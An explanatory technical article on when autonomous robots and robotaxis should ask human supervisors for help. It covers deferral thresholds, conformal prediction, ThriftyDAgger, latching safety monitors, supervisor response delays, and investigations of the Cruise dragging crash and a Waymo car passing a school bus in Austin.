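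Confidence was also an unreliable guide when the model was too inaccurate. The researchers trained the same model on between 5 and 70 per cent of the data to find the accuracy at which its confidence became a reliable guide to its errors. That accuracy was about 33 per cent on one dataset, 58 on another and 70 on the third. An airport therefore can't use a minimum accuracy set for another robot and has to measure one on its own tasks.

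In a simple simulation by Gaus and colleagues, a virtual robot could go left, right or straight through a narrow passage, or fall back on a cautious default. Its collision rate rose from 7 to 35 per cent as it made a larger share of decisions alone. The team had arbitrarily assigned the seven filmed activities to the three manoeuvres, so these figures illustrate the trade-off but don't predict how a real robot would perform.

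They also give a formula for choosing the threshold, which adds the cost of errors on the cases handled to a fixed cost for each case deferred. This applies the cost rule to a whole workload, but counts the person's mistakes only as part of the fixed cost. The team tested errors that cost between half as much and 20 times as much as a deferral. In the starting example above, the ratio is about 67 (1,000 points against 15), so even that modest safety case is outside the tested range.

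### Learning where the person is stronger

A single average for *h* can mislead as badly as a poor estimate of *p*, because supervisors may be excellent at reading cones and much worse at telling whether a distant figure is a police officer. Learning to defer is a training method that accounts for this variation by using both the correct answers and the answers people gave to the same cases. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the problem. The standard starting point for the mathematics is Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020).

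Mozannar and Sontag first consider the case where all errors are equally bad and asking the person carries no penalty. The ideal policy is then to defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the machine's best answer. Adding a penalty for each question gives the cost rule. To teach a machine the ideal policy, they add "defer" to its possible outputs. During training, the correct answer always earns credit, and "defer" also earns credit in cases the person got right. They prove that a model with the lowest possible training loss follows that policy. The proof assumes the model has unlimited flexibility, so a small model or a small data set can still fall short.

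One of their experiments used small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, each labelled by about 50 online workers. A simulated average worker was right 95.2 per cent of the time, but only 91.0 per cent on cats. The machine and the worker together reached 96.3 per cent. The machine classified just over half the images itself and got 99.2 per cent of those right. A rival method, which estimated the machine's and the worker's confidence separately and then compared them, reached 95.1 per cent, no better than the worker alone.

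These figures imply that the worker got only about 93 per cent of the deferred images right, presumably because the machine had kept the easy ones. Robot supervisors can likewise expect harder questions as the robots improve, and *h* on those questions will be higher than any figure measured on ordinary cases. An operator who uses the ordinary figure in the cost rule will make the robots ask too often and rely too much on the answers.

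Deferral can also distribute errors unfairly. In Mozannar and Sontag's test on offensive tweets, a classifier's false-flag rate was 23 percentage points higher for harmless tweets in African-American English than for other harmless tweets. The gap was 3 points for a simulated moderator, but it grew to 45 when the rival method combined the two. The owner of a patrol robot should therefore check who is wrongly flagged by the combined decisions of the robot and the guard, because checking each separately could miss the problem.

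Robot operators will find the training data harder to collect than the researchers did. A robotaxi's log contains the supervisor's advice and what happened next, but often not the right answer. Replaying recorded scenes to supervisors would help, and they wouldn't need to answer every one. In the photograph experiment, the team used human answers on 5,000 images to estimate where people would go wrong on another 50,000.

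### Conformal prediction, step by step

Unlike these methods, conformal prediction guarantees a particular success rate under stated conditions. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots that plan with a large language model, the kind of text-predicting software behind chatbots. In one example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter.

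1. The researchers collect a calibration set of 400 scenarios like those the robot will meet. In each, the language model proposes four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and a person marks the correct option.
2. The language model assigns a probability to every option. Each scenario's score is 1 minus the probability of the correct option, so a high score means that the model did badly.
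3. The researchers choose an acceptable failure rate, say 15 per cent, and sort the scores from low to high. They take the score at position 401 × 0.85, rounded up, which is the 341st. This is the quantile, *q*.
4. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. These options form its set of possible actions.
5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it presents them to a person, who chooses.

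Suppose *q* is 0.8, so the robot keeps options with a probability of 0.2 or more. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.38, both stay in the set and the robot asks. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", the model might have given that option 0.95, and the robot would have gone ahead.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 401 possible positions among theirs. The score therefore has at least a 341 in 401 chance, just over 85 per cent, of being no higher than *q*, in which case the correct option is in the set. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter cut-off so that they can be 99 per cent sure the guarantee holds for the particular 400 scenarios they drew.

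The argument doesn't need a calibrated language model. A poor model produces a higher *q*, larger sets and more questions. When the researchers replaced Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, about 87 per cent of plans still succeeded, but the robot needed help in 86 per cent of cases, up from 67 per cent. Both models are now far out of date. With current models, the robot would need a different amount of help, but the procedure would be the same.

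The guarantee still requires that new scenarios resemble the calibration set, that the person always answers correctly (*h* is zero), and that the robot perceives the objects correctly and can carry out its plan. The last condition failed in the kitchen tests. With a target of 85 per cent, the robot chose an acceptable plan 87 per cent of the time but completed only 76 per cent of the tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan and not its physical execution.

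In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, some of which it had not been told. It completed 74 per cent of the tasks, just below the target of 75 per cent, compared with 38 per cent when it never asked for help. But it asked in 92 per cent of the trials. A simpler method, which adds up the model's probabilities until they reach a set total, asked in every trial and succeeded about as often. Either rate would be unmanageable for one supervisor with dozens of guide robots, although the researchers had deliberately made the instructions ambiguous.

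For safety decisions, the larger weakness is that the guarantee is an average over all scenarios and does not account for how bad each failure is. A robot could meet its 85 per cent target while failing every time there is a metal bowl. Lowering the acceptable failure rate to 1.5 per cent would move the cut-off to the 395th of the 400 scores, so how often the robot defers would depend on the half-dozen worst scenarios the researchers happened to collect.

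A person also picks the failure rate, without calculating the burden of questions or the harm from errors. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) compares two policies for a robot that has to find a requested object. One weighs completing the task against the burden of interaction, while the conformal policy uses a risk level that the researchers select by hand.

### Different questions for different kinds of doubt

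Later work has dropped the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), the robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each with a learned simulator, and describes the results in words. It then uses a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to judge which description fits the instruction, and conformal prediction to decide which options to keep. If several remain, the robot asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over and correct its movement.

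Yuan and colleagues' method distinguishes requests for a spoken clarification from requests that demand more of a person. In a real cup-sorting task, people had to intervene for 6 per cent of the steps, compared with 10 per cent when they watched and stepped in as they saw fit, and 16 per cent when disagreement among several copies of the robot's control software triggered the request. In a harder block-insertion task, the figures were 5, 6 and 26 per cent. The first comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage, because Yuan and colleagues count a spoken clarification as a single step, however long the user takes to answer. A guide robot could make the same distinction by asking the traveller which "gate by the café" she means and calling the duty manager only when it cannot get there.

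In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) set the threshold based on how often whole tasks fail. They run the robot through calibration tasks at each candidate threshold and count the failures. They keep only the thresholds whose failure counts would be very unlikely if the true failure rate exceeded the limit, then pick the one with the fewest requests. In simulation, the robot reached its target success rate in 11 of 12 settings.

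They also tested the robot asking for help just as often but at random moments, a comparison that more studies should include. For one of the three robot models, the average success rate was 62.8 per cent with no help, 65.5 per cent with random requests and 72.0 per cent with requests chosen by estimated uncertainty, so most of the gain came from the timing of the questions. However, the robot asked at 49 per cent of its decision points to achieve this gain, and the answers came instantly from software standing in for a person.

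Liu and colleagues store the corrections as examples for the robot to draw on later. They recalibrate the threshold each time they add examples, because new examples change both the robot's actions and its uncertainty. The same should apply to any fleet that receives software updates, since a threshold that was right for one version may let the next version make too many mistakes.

### A limit on help, and a second threshold

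A company with few supervisors may prefer to start from the amount of help they can give. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for this, designed for robots that learn by imitating a person, who takes control when the robot asks and hands it back later.

Either novelty or risk can trigger a request. To detect novelty, the researchers train several versions of the control software on different samples of the person's demonstrations. A situation counts as novel if the versions propose very different movements. Risk is 1 minus the estimated chance of completing the task from that point, with later success counting for less. The risk trigger covers familiar but delicate moments, such as lowering a ring over a peg. The novelty trigger applies regardless of the risk estimate, because that estimate is reliable only in situations like those in the training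 data.

The operator sets a limit on how often the robot can ask for help, for example 1 per cent of time steps. The method then sets separate thresholds for novelty and risk, each placed so that 1 per cent of the situations the robot has already met would exceed it. In the peg task, novelty caused switches at 1.15 per cent of steps and risk at 0.79 per cent, so the combined rate was nearly twice the nominal limit.

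The robot must pass a stricter test to take back control. Its proposed movement must be close to what the person is doing, and the risk must be below the median of past situations, which is much lower than the level that triggered the request. With a single threshold, a robot whose risk hovered around it would call the supervisor, take back control and call again a second later. A guide robot could also use two thresholds in crowds, calling for help when it has less than a metre of clearance and resuming alone only when it has two.

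In simulation, the trained robot completed the peg task in 73 of 100 attempts without help and in all 20 attempts with help. Even with help, it succeeded in only 12 of 20 attempts when the novelty trigger was removed, and in 18 of 20 when the risk trigger was removed. A real surgical robot threading a cable around pegs succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts alone and in all 15 with help.

Ten volunteers also supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session, compared with 5.1 under the best earlier method, and the volunteers matched 33 pairs of cards instead of 21. They stepped in about eight times per session. When the volunteers had no card game and watched all three robots, deciding for themselves when to step in, they stepped in more often and the robots completed only 5.1 tasks.

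The study was small, and its supervisors took direct control, which most robotaxi companies say they don't allow. The limit on help also has a drawback, because it fixes how often the robot asks without anyone having to state how serious an error would be. If a company halves the limit because two supervisors have left, it accepts more risk from every robot. The cost rule would at least make the company state how serious it considers an error.

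### When the robot is confident and wrong

All these methods depend on some internal sign of uncertainty, so a robot with high confidence in a wrong answer will not defer. This is the most serious objection to letting robots decide when to ask for help. The Waymo cars that drove into a freeway closure in November may have had this problem, but neither the company nor the state has published how the cars' software assessed the road.

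Gaus and colleagues withheld a fifth of the activities from the software's training, then tested it on them. On the first-person videos, its average confidence was 74 per cent for activities it had never seen and 66 per cent for familiar ones. It had probably matched each new activity to the most similar one it had learned. A robot that asks a supervisor for help when its confidence is low would have asked less often about the new activities, which it was certain to get wrong.

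Conformal prediction doesn't remove the problem. If no calibration scenario contains a wheelchair ramp folded across a corridor, the cut-off's guarantee does not apply to that situation. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the microwave example, accept that uncertainty alone is unlikely to catch every dangerous situation and that too much deferral can overwhelm the people who answer. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of safety in robot manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) list "immature uncertainty-triggered intervention" among the field's persistent gaps.

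One remedy is a separate monitor that checks the robot and can trigger a request itself. Its value depends on whether its mistakes differ from the robot's. Suppose a robot misses 2 per cent of lane closures and a monitor misses 10 per cent. If their errors are unrelated, together they will miss only 0.2 per cent of closures. But if they share a camera, and glare makes the monitor miss 80 per cent of the closures that the robot misses, together they will miss 1.6 per cent, which is little better than the robot alone.

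Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, built a small monitor that runs beside a robot's control software and predicts when the robot needs help. In failed runs, the monitor called for help at 47 per cent of steps, compared with 12 per cent for a conformal threshold. In successful runs the figures were 5 and 3 per cent, so the extra warnings came with few extra false alarms. However, the monitor relies on the control software's own uncertainty. It can find patterns in that uncertainty that a single threshold misses, but it has little evidence of an error when the software is wrong and its uncertainty is low. For a patrol robot, a door sensor or a wall-mounted camera would be a more independent check, because neither uses the robot's own view of the scene.

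The second remedy is detecting unfamiliar input, and the evidence for it is mixed. ThriftyDAgger succeeded reliably only with its novelty trigger. But when Gaus and colleagues used ordinary uncertainty to pick out the withheld activities, it scored 0.35, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.67 when the withheld activities were rare. They recommend dedicated detectors for new categories but did not test them. Sinha and colleagues question whether "unfamiliar" still has a clear meaning for robots whose software learned from much of the internet.

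Unfamiliarity is also a poor measure of danger. Liu and colleagues tried having a robot request help based on how different the camera image looked from stored examples. The robot asked at 60 per cent of decision points, more often than it did with learned uncertainty, and succeeded less often. Robots that trigger on novelty would send many requests when an airport put up Christmas decorations, but none for a wet floor that looked like a dry one.

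The third remedy is a fixed rule that applies regardless of the robot's confidence. A guide robot might always ask before entering a lift with a passenger in a wheelchair, and a patrol robot might always ask before reporting a person to the police. Such rules need no estimate of *p* and are easy to audit, but the robot still has to detect the condition that triggers them. A rule is much stronger when the robot learns of the condition from a source other than its own perception, such as a map, a clock, a badge reader or a road authority's list of planned closures.

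Fixed rules also take up the supervisor's time, and *W* and *A* can be used to estimate whether a rule is worthwhile. With *W* at 1,000 and *A* at 5, a rule is worthwhile if it prevents at least one wrong action in every 200 requests. If a rule makes a robot ask at a certain door 200 times a day and prevents one error a month, it wastes the supervisor's time unless an error at that door would do far more harm than usual.

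A robot that carries passengers or guards a building should first have fixed rules for the few situations with the worst outcomes, then a monitor with its own sensors if the budget allows. In ordinary cases, it can use calibrated confidence to judge whether to defer. Novelty detection is worth trying, but operators should test it on unexpected situations from their own site before relying on it.

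None of this shows how often the robot acts wrongly without asking, because those cases never reach a supervisor. To find them, supervisors have to review decisions that the robot took alone. If they check 300 chosen at random and find no mistakes, the operator can be about 95 per cent sure that the error rate is below 1 per cent. At 5 points a question, the review carries the same penalty as one and a half wrong actions. Any mistakes the supervisors find are good candidates for a new fixed rule.

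## What the robot does while it waits for an answer

After a robot sends a question, it may still be moving and may be in somebody's way. A supervisor might need ten seconds to look at a picture and reply, and a guide robot travelling at one metre a second covers ten metres in that time. Its designers have to decide in advance what it does while it waits and what it does if no reply comes.

### Five states and the conditions between them

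Engineers usually write this behaviour as a state machine, which is a list of states and the conditions that take the robot from one to another. Five states cover most cases. The robot continues, slows, stops, moves to a safer place, or calls for help on site. For a guide robot or a car, the conditions might look like this:

| From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Slow | The robot has sent a question about something ahead of it |
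| Slow | Stop | The distance left has shrunk to the robot's stopping distance, and no answer has come |
| Continue or slow | Stop | No safe path remains, the robot has lost track of its position, or it has hit someone |
| Continue or slow | Move to a safer place | The connection has been down longer than a set time |
| Stop | Move to a safer place | The first timeout has expired or the robot is blocking a place where it must not wait; the way is clear; the robot has not hit anyone |
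| Stop or move | Call for help on site | The second timeout has expired, the robot cannot move safely, or it has hit someone |
| Any waiting state | Continue | An answer has arrived, it still fits the scene, and the robot has a safe path |

Slowing down gives the supervisor more time to answer. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres a second asks about cones 60 metres ahead, and it brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 25 metres to stop, so it can wait 3.5 seconds before it has to brake. If it slows to 5 metres a second as soon as it asks, it can wait 9.5 seconds.

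The robot may also answer its own question and carry on, as Waymo's cars usually do. That is reasonable when the robot was unsure of a fact and then got a better view, but not when it needs a human's authorization.

The two timeouts depend on how long answers normally take. If 95 per cent of answers arrive within 20 seconds, a robot with a first timeout of 20 seconds will move aside for one request in 20. This hardly matters if the robot only rolls to the nearest wall. A car in a live lane might have to move after five seconds, which would cause many needless manoeuvres. Both timeouts should run from the first request, because a robot that restarts them each time it asks again could stand in a corridor all night. None of the seven companies that wrote to Senator Markey gave him a timeout in seconds.

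A lost connection needs its own rule because the robot can no longer contact anyone. The control room has to detect the loss, for example with an alarm that goes off when a robot misses several regular status messages, and send someone to the robot's last known position. According to the companies' letters, a Waymo car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds an appropriate place to pull over, while a Motional car moves to a safe position or stays in one. An airport robot that passes through a basement with poor reception every day could have a longer time limit without contact there, provided its scope lets it work unsupervised for that long.

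### A robot that does not restart itself

*Robust Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (Heydari Shahna, Mustalahti and Mattila, 2026) describes a smaller state machine in enough detail to work through. It runs on a six-tonne off-road robot that uses a pair of cameras to find its position. The paper's term for the software is "supervisor", but "monitor" is clearer here because no person takes part.

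For each trip, the monitor uses a circle centred halfway between the start and the goal. The circle's radius, *O*, is half the distance to the goal plus a margin. The robot's distance from the centre is *E*. Every 0.05 seconds the monitor checks *E* and the position signal, and chooses one of four modes:

1. **Run.** While *E*/*O* is below 0.85, the robot follows its planned motion.
2. **Warning.** From 0.85 upwards, the monitor reduces the robot's speed.
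3. **Brake.** If the robot comes within 10 centimetres of the circle, or its position signal looks faulty, it slows to a standstill at 0.1 metres per second squared.
4. **Safe return.** Once the robot has stopped, the monitor replaces its goal with a fixed inspection site, and the robot drives there.

The signal counts as faulty if the estimated position jumps by more than 10 centimetres, if the heading jumps by more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), or if no position arrives for half a second.

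Suppose the goal is 20 metres away and the margin is 2 metres, which makes the radius 12 metres. The robot starts 10 metres from the centre, in run mode. If it strays to 10.2 metres from the centre, it has to slow down, and at 11.9 metres it brakes.

The researchers prove that the robot cannot cross the last 10 centimetres between one check and the next. At its top planned speed of 0.25 metres a second, it moves little more than a centimetre in that time. The proof does not cover braking. From top speed the robot needs about 31 centimetres to stop, so the warning mode must already have slowed it to below roughly 0.14 metres a second for it to stop inside the circle. If the cameras fail at top speed, the robot travels about 12 centimetres before the half-second timeout and another 31 while braking.

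After braking, the monitor latches: it stays out of run mode even if every reading returns to normal. This is sensible because a normal reading doesn't prove the fault has gone. A position estimate that has jumped three metres may then stay steady but still be three metres out. A robot that resumed by itself could also alternate between braking and driving as a loose cable made and broke contact. ThriftyDAgger, the two-threshold method from the previous section, lets a robot take back control once its estimated risk is low enough, whereas releasing a latch requires something from outside the robot, such as an inspection.

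Heydari Shahna and colleagues tested the monitor with one artificial fault on asphalt and one on loose soil. Both times the robot braked and returned to its starting point, in an area without obstacles. It ended within a centimetre of the target according to its own cameras, but the fault had disturbed their position signal. This is the weak part of the design for a busy building, because the robot has to navigate back using a position estimate that may be wrong. In a crowded terminal it would do better to stay where it is and call someone.

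A designer could add a person to this algorithm by having the robot ask a supervisor what to do after it brakes and before any safe return. The robot stops and sends a picture and the reason for braking, and the supervisor chooses between a return, a restart and a visit from a technician. Only her answer releases the latch, and if she never answers, the second timeout sends the technician.

### Where the seconds go

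The delay between a question and its answer has three parts:

total delay = transmission both ways + time in the queue + the supervisor's handling time

Senator Markey asked the companies how long after a request a person begins to interact with the vehicle. Most of the figures he received cover only transmission time. His office later obtained some worst-case figures from the companies' staff.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
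|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Not published |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Motional | 300 ms to the supervisor, 80 ms back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not published | Not published |

Suppose a request waits four seconds in a queue and the supervisor needs eight seconds to answer it. The total is 12.3 seconds with Waymo's US figures and 12.5 with its figures for the Philippines. The wait in the queue can grow by much more than this 0.2-second difference when many robots ask at once, as Waymo's cars did during a San Francisco blackout. No company has published its queueing times, although they are the part of the delay most likely to get worse on a bad day.

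Transmission delay matters far more in remote driving, where the driver has to correct the steering continuously. A car at 25 mph travels 3.4 metres in 300 milliseconds, so with that delay it is already 3.4 metres beyond where the remote driver sees it, and her correction then takes time to reach the car. The senator's office cites a 2019 study suggesting that 300 milliseconds can be enough to make remote driving dangerous. Tesla lets a supervisor take over only at 2 mph or less and caps her speed at 10 mph, at which the car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

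A supervisor who tells a stopped car which lane is open makes only one decision, so an extra fifth of a second of delay does little harm. Zoox similarly argues in its letter that delay is a less critical measure of safety for its cars than for remote driving.

The senator's office disagrees, and part of its case is strong. Companies say that a car can always reach a safe stop without help, but that assumes the car can get off the road by itself in the kind of situation that confused it. The office also points out that no research or federal standard has established how much delay is too much for remote assistance, so each company sets its own limit. And some cars, including Waymo's, may still be moving while they wait for an answer.

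The office's criticism of overseas centres is less convincing on delay, because being overseas adds about a tenth of a second each way. In the school bus incident the office cites, the Waymo car had stopped before it sent its question, and the supervisor who gave the wrong answer was in Michigan, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

A bigger problem is that the answer may be out of date when it arrives. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that the surroundings keep changing while a robot senses and computes, so a well-chosen target can be out of date before the robot acts on it. In 12 seconds a pedestrian can walk about 17 metres. A car can check for pedestrians itself before it moves, but it may be unable to recheck what it asked about, because it asked only when it could not judge that itself. Each answer could therefore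 carry an expiry time. "The left lane is closed" might hold for several minutes, while "the bus has no signals on" should expire almost at once.

### Moving after a collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the next nine seconds from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned:

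| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The taxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Supervisors in Arizona connect to its video and audio |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip makes the software begin to slow the taxi |
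| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

The taxi paused for a twentieth of a second. A message takes three times as long to reach a supervisor over Waymo's current US connections. The taxi moved because its software was trying to reach a safe stop at the roadside. It could have continued pulling over for up to 100 feet, according to the report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. Koopman notes that the industry's term for such a stop, "minimal risk condition", does not guarantee that the risk is as low as possible.

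After a crash, Cruise's software could either keep the vehicle stopped or pull it over. According to the company's recall filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the choice depended on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software could choose wrongly when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the vehicle's path. The recall covered 950 vehicles, and NHTSA (2023) warned that further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury.

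In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman argues that the taxi should have needed a supervisor's approval before it moved again. He says that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging entirely, and that a brief wait is worth blocking a lane. He suspects that public criticism of stranded robotaxis had pushed the designers towards clearing the road quickly.

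A supervisor would probably have kept the taxi still, but the evidence is limited. Notes from Cruise's interviews record one supervisor who saw the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and another who saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel's investigators could not question either, since one declined and the other did not reply. Cruise's remote team also reportedly classed the event as a "minor collision", and a supervisor who believed that might have approved the pull-over. Waiting for an answer would still have given somebody a chance to stop it. A bystander called the emergency services two minutes after the crash, and there is no sign that anyone at Cruise did.

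NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a school zone when a nine-year-old girl ran out between two vehicles in a queue. The car braked, hit her and stopped in its lane almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A supervisor in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. Waymo says the car was travelling at less than 6 mph when it hit her, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

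The stop, the emergency call and the supervised move came in the order Koopman recommends. This case was much easier, though, because the girl had got up and walked away, so nobody had to work out whether she was under the car. The preliminary findings do not record when the car moved to the kerb, so they do not show how long it blocked the lane.

Waymo's written policy is less cautious than what happened in Santa Monica. The company told the senator that an alert asking a supervisor to confirm a collision should arrive in about 100 milliseconds, and that the car will pull over "with or without this confirmation". Waymo did not explain in its letter how the car first rules out a person underneath it. Without such a check, the policy would allow the kind of pullover that injured the pedestrian in San Francisco.

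After a robot has hit someone, neither a timeout nor a lost connection should make it move. A car that cannot tell where the injured person is has no safe direction to move in, so it should stay still even in a fast lane. Because a stationary car there could cause a second crash, it should instantly alert a supervisor and switch on its hazard lights. If a guide robot stops with a wheel on a traveller's foot, staying there also hurts the traveller, so it should release its brakes and let people push it off.

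### When the stop itself does harm

A two-legged robot, unlike a wheeled robot on a level floor, has to keep adjusting its balance to stay upright. An emergency stop that cuts its power could make it fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. It should instead stop in a stable stance or a controlled crouch, with its power still on. If its battery is nearly empty, it should crouch before asking its question.

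A patrol robot that stops in a doorway to ask about an obstacle can block an exit. If its scope lists the doorway as a place where it must not wait, it should back out before it asks. It also needs to keep monitoring its surroundings while it waits. If a fire alarm sounds, it should go to the nearest listed waiting place, even if no one has answered.

A stopped Waymo car in Austin, Texas, didn't respond to such a change in March 2026. Early on a Sunday morning, after a mass shooting, the car was attempting a U-turn near the scene when it stopped sideways across the road with an ambulance behind it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* describes a bystander's video in which a police officer arrives after about 30 seconds and scans a code on the car to reach Waymo's specialists. He took about 30 seconds to get in and nearly another minute to switch off the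 automated driving system and drive the car into a garage.

Waymo says the episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and the police reported no serious consequences. Cooper Lohr of Consumer Reports, an advocacy group, still called it "an unacceptable operational failure", while the local ambulance service said its crews are trained to handle stuck driverless vehicles. Both can be right, because the recovery procedure worked but took an officer away from a mass shooting, and another ambulance in the same situation may have no other route.

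It is unclear from Axios' account whether the car had asked a supervisor for help. If it had, advice would have been of limited use to a car that could not select a manoeuvre. Tesla's low-speed remote driving is meant for this sort of problem and lets a supervisor move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a narrower tool that can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles. As of February 2026, the company had used it only in training. Both tools need a working connection and a clear view around the car, but a panicking crowd may disrupt the connection and block the view.

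Guide and patrol robots are easier to move out of the way because most weigh far less than a car. A clearly marked brake release would let a guard or paramedic push the robot aside in a few seconds, without making a phone call or scanning a code. The release should work without power, since a flat battery is one of the more likely reasons a robot would be stuck in a doorway.

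## What the supervisor can answer, and when the robot should refuse

Supervisors' software limits what they can send back to the robot, and each company sets different limits. Most supervisors never have the complete control that a paramedic briefly has when pushing a stalled robot out of a doorway.

### Five kinds of answer

The table lists the supervisor's possible answers, from least to most control over the robot's movement. The last column is based on the companies' letters to Senator Markey.

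| Answer | Example for a guide robot | Companies that describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Supply a fact | "That rope closes the queue" | Waymo, Zoox, Aurora |
| Approve the robot's plan | "Yes, go through the roped-off queue" | Motional, May Mobility |
| Propose a path | "Go round the left side of the kiosk" | Waymo, Motional, May Mobility, Zoox, Tesla |
| Issue a discrete command | "Back up half a metre" | Tesla; Motional in some situations; Waymo in training only |
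| Drive remotely | The supervisor steers with a joystick | Tesla, at up to 10 mph |

The simplest tasks for Waymo's supervisors include checking whether a car is clean or still has someone inside. Motional's supervisors may also direct a car to move or stop at an emergency scene. Interiano compares Aurora's supervisors to the dispatchers who already advise human truck drivers, but does not say whether the supervisors can draw a path. Nuro, the seventh company, mentions only "limited, structured input".

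Tesla gives its supervisors the most authority. They can move a car a short distance forwards or backwards, lock or unlock its doors, reboot its systems and change its destination. If nothing else works, a supervisor may drive the car herself at low speed, once Tesla's software has checked the connection quality and the car's condition.

Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph comes close to remote driving. The main difference is that the tool uses fixed steering angles, while a remote driver would correct the car's course continuously.

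Supplying a fact gives a supervisor the least control over the robot's movement, but a fact can be the hardest answer for the robot to check. The robot can check a proposed path against its sensor data, but it usually asks for a fact because its sensors could not settle the matter.

### A school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, broke state law after a supervisor gave it a one-word answer. The NTSB's preliminary findings are in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

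At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus travelling west stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The street has two through lanes in each direction, with no divider between the two directions. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

An empty Waymo car, travelling east in the left through lane, was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the next lane. The stopped Waymo sent a supervisor the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed on the Waymo's right, and then the supervisor, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo set off and passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind did the same. In total, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, without a crash.

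The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Its preliminary findings do not cover what the supervisor saw, how long the supervisor looked, or whether the screen offered any answer besides yes and no. The question also asked about two things at once, so "No" could have meant that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. Four drivers had already ignored the bus. If the supervisor saw them on the video, the supervisor may have thought there was nothing to stop for.

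In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that NTSB has since added another case, in which a Waymo passed a bus on 25 March.

Waymo had already recalled its software once over school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explained that a car stopped for a bus could set off again because the software classified the car as blocking the bus. Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the January incident on East Oltorf Street. The fault does not involve a supervisor, so it does not explain that incident.

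In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate for 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The total is confidential, and there is no public figure for how many involved a supervisor. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

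### Why the car did not refuse

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats the Austin case as evidence against the companies' claim that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. The claim may still be true in a narrow sense. Waymo says in its letter that its system refuses "path suggestions that are unsafe", and that it tests this in every software release. The supervisor in Michigan supplied a fact rather than a path, and the car used that fact to choose its own path.

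The path past the bus was probably always in *S* (the safe paths from the section on scope), because no one was in the way. It was outside *L* (the safe paths that are also lawful) as long as the bus might have active signals. The answer "No" removed that reason for excluding it. A collision check only tests whether a path is in *S*, so it probably would not have rejected this one.

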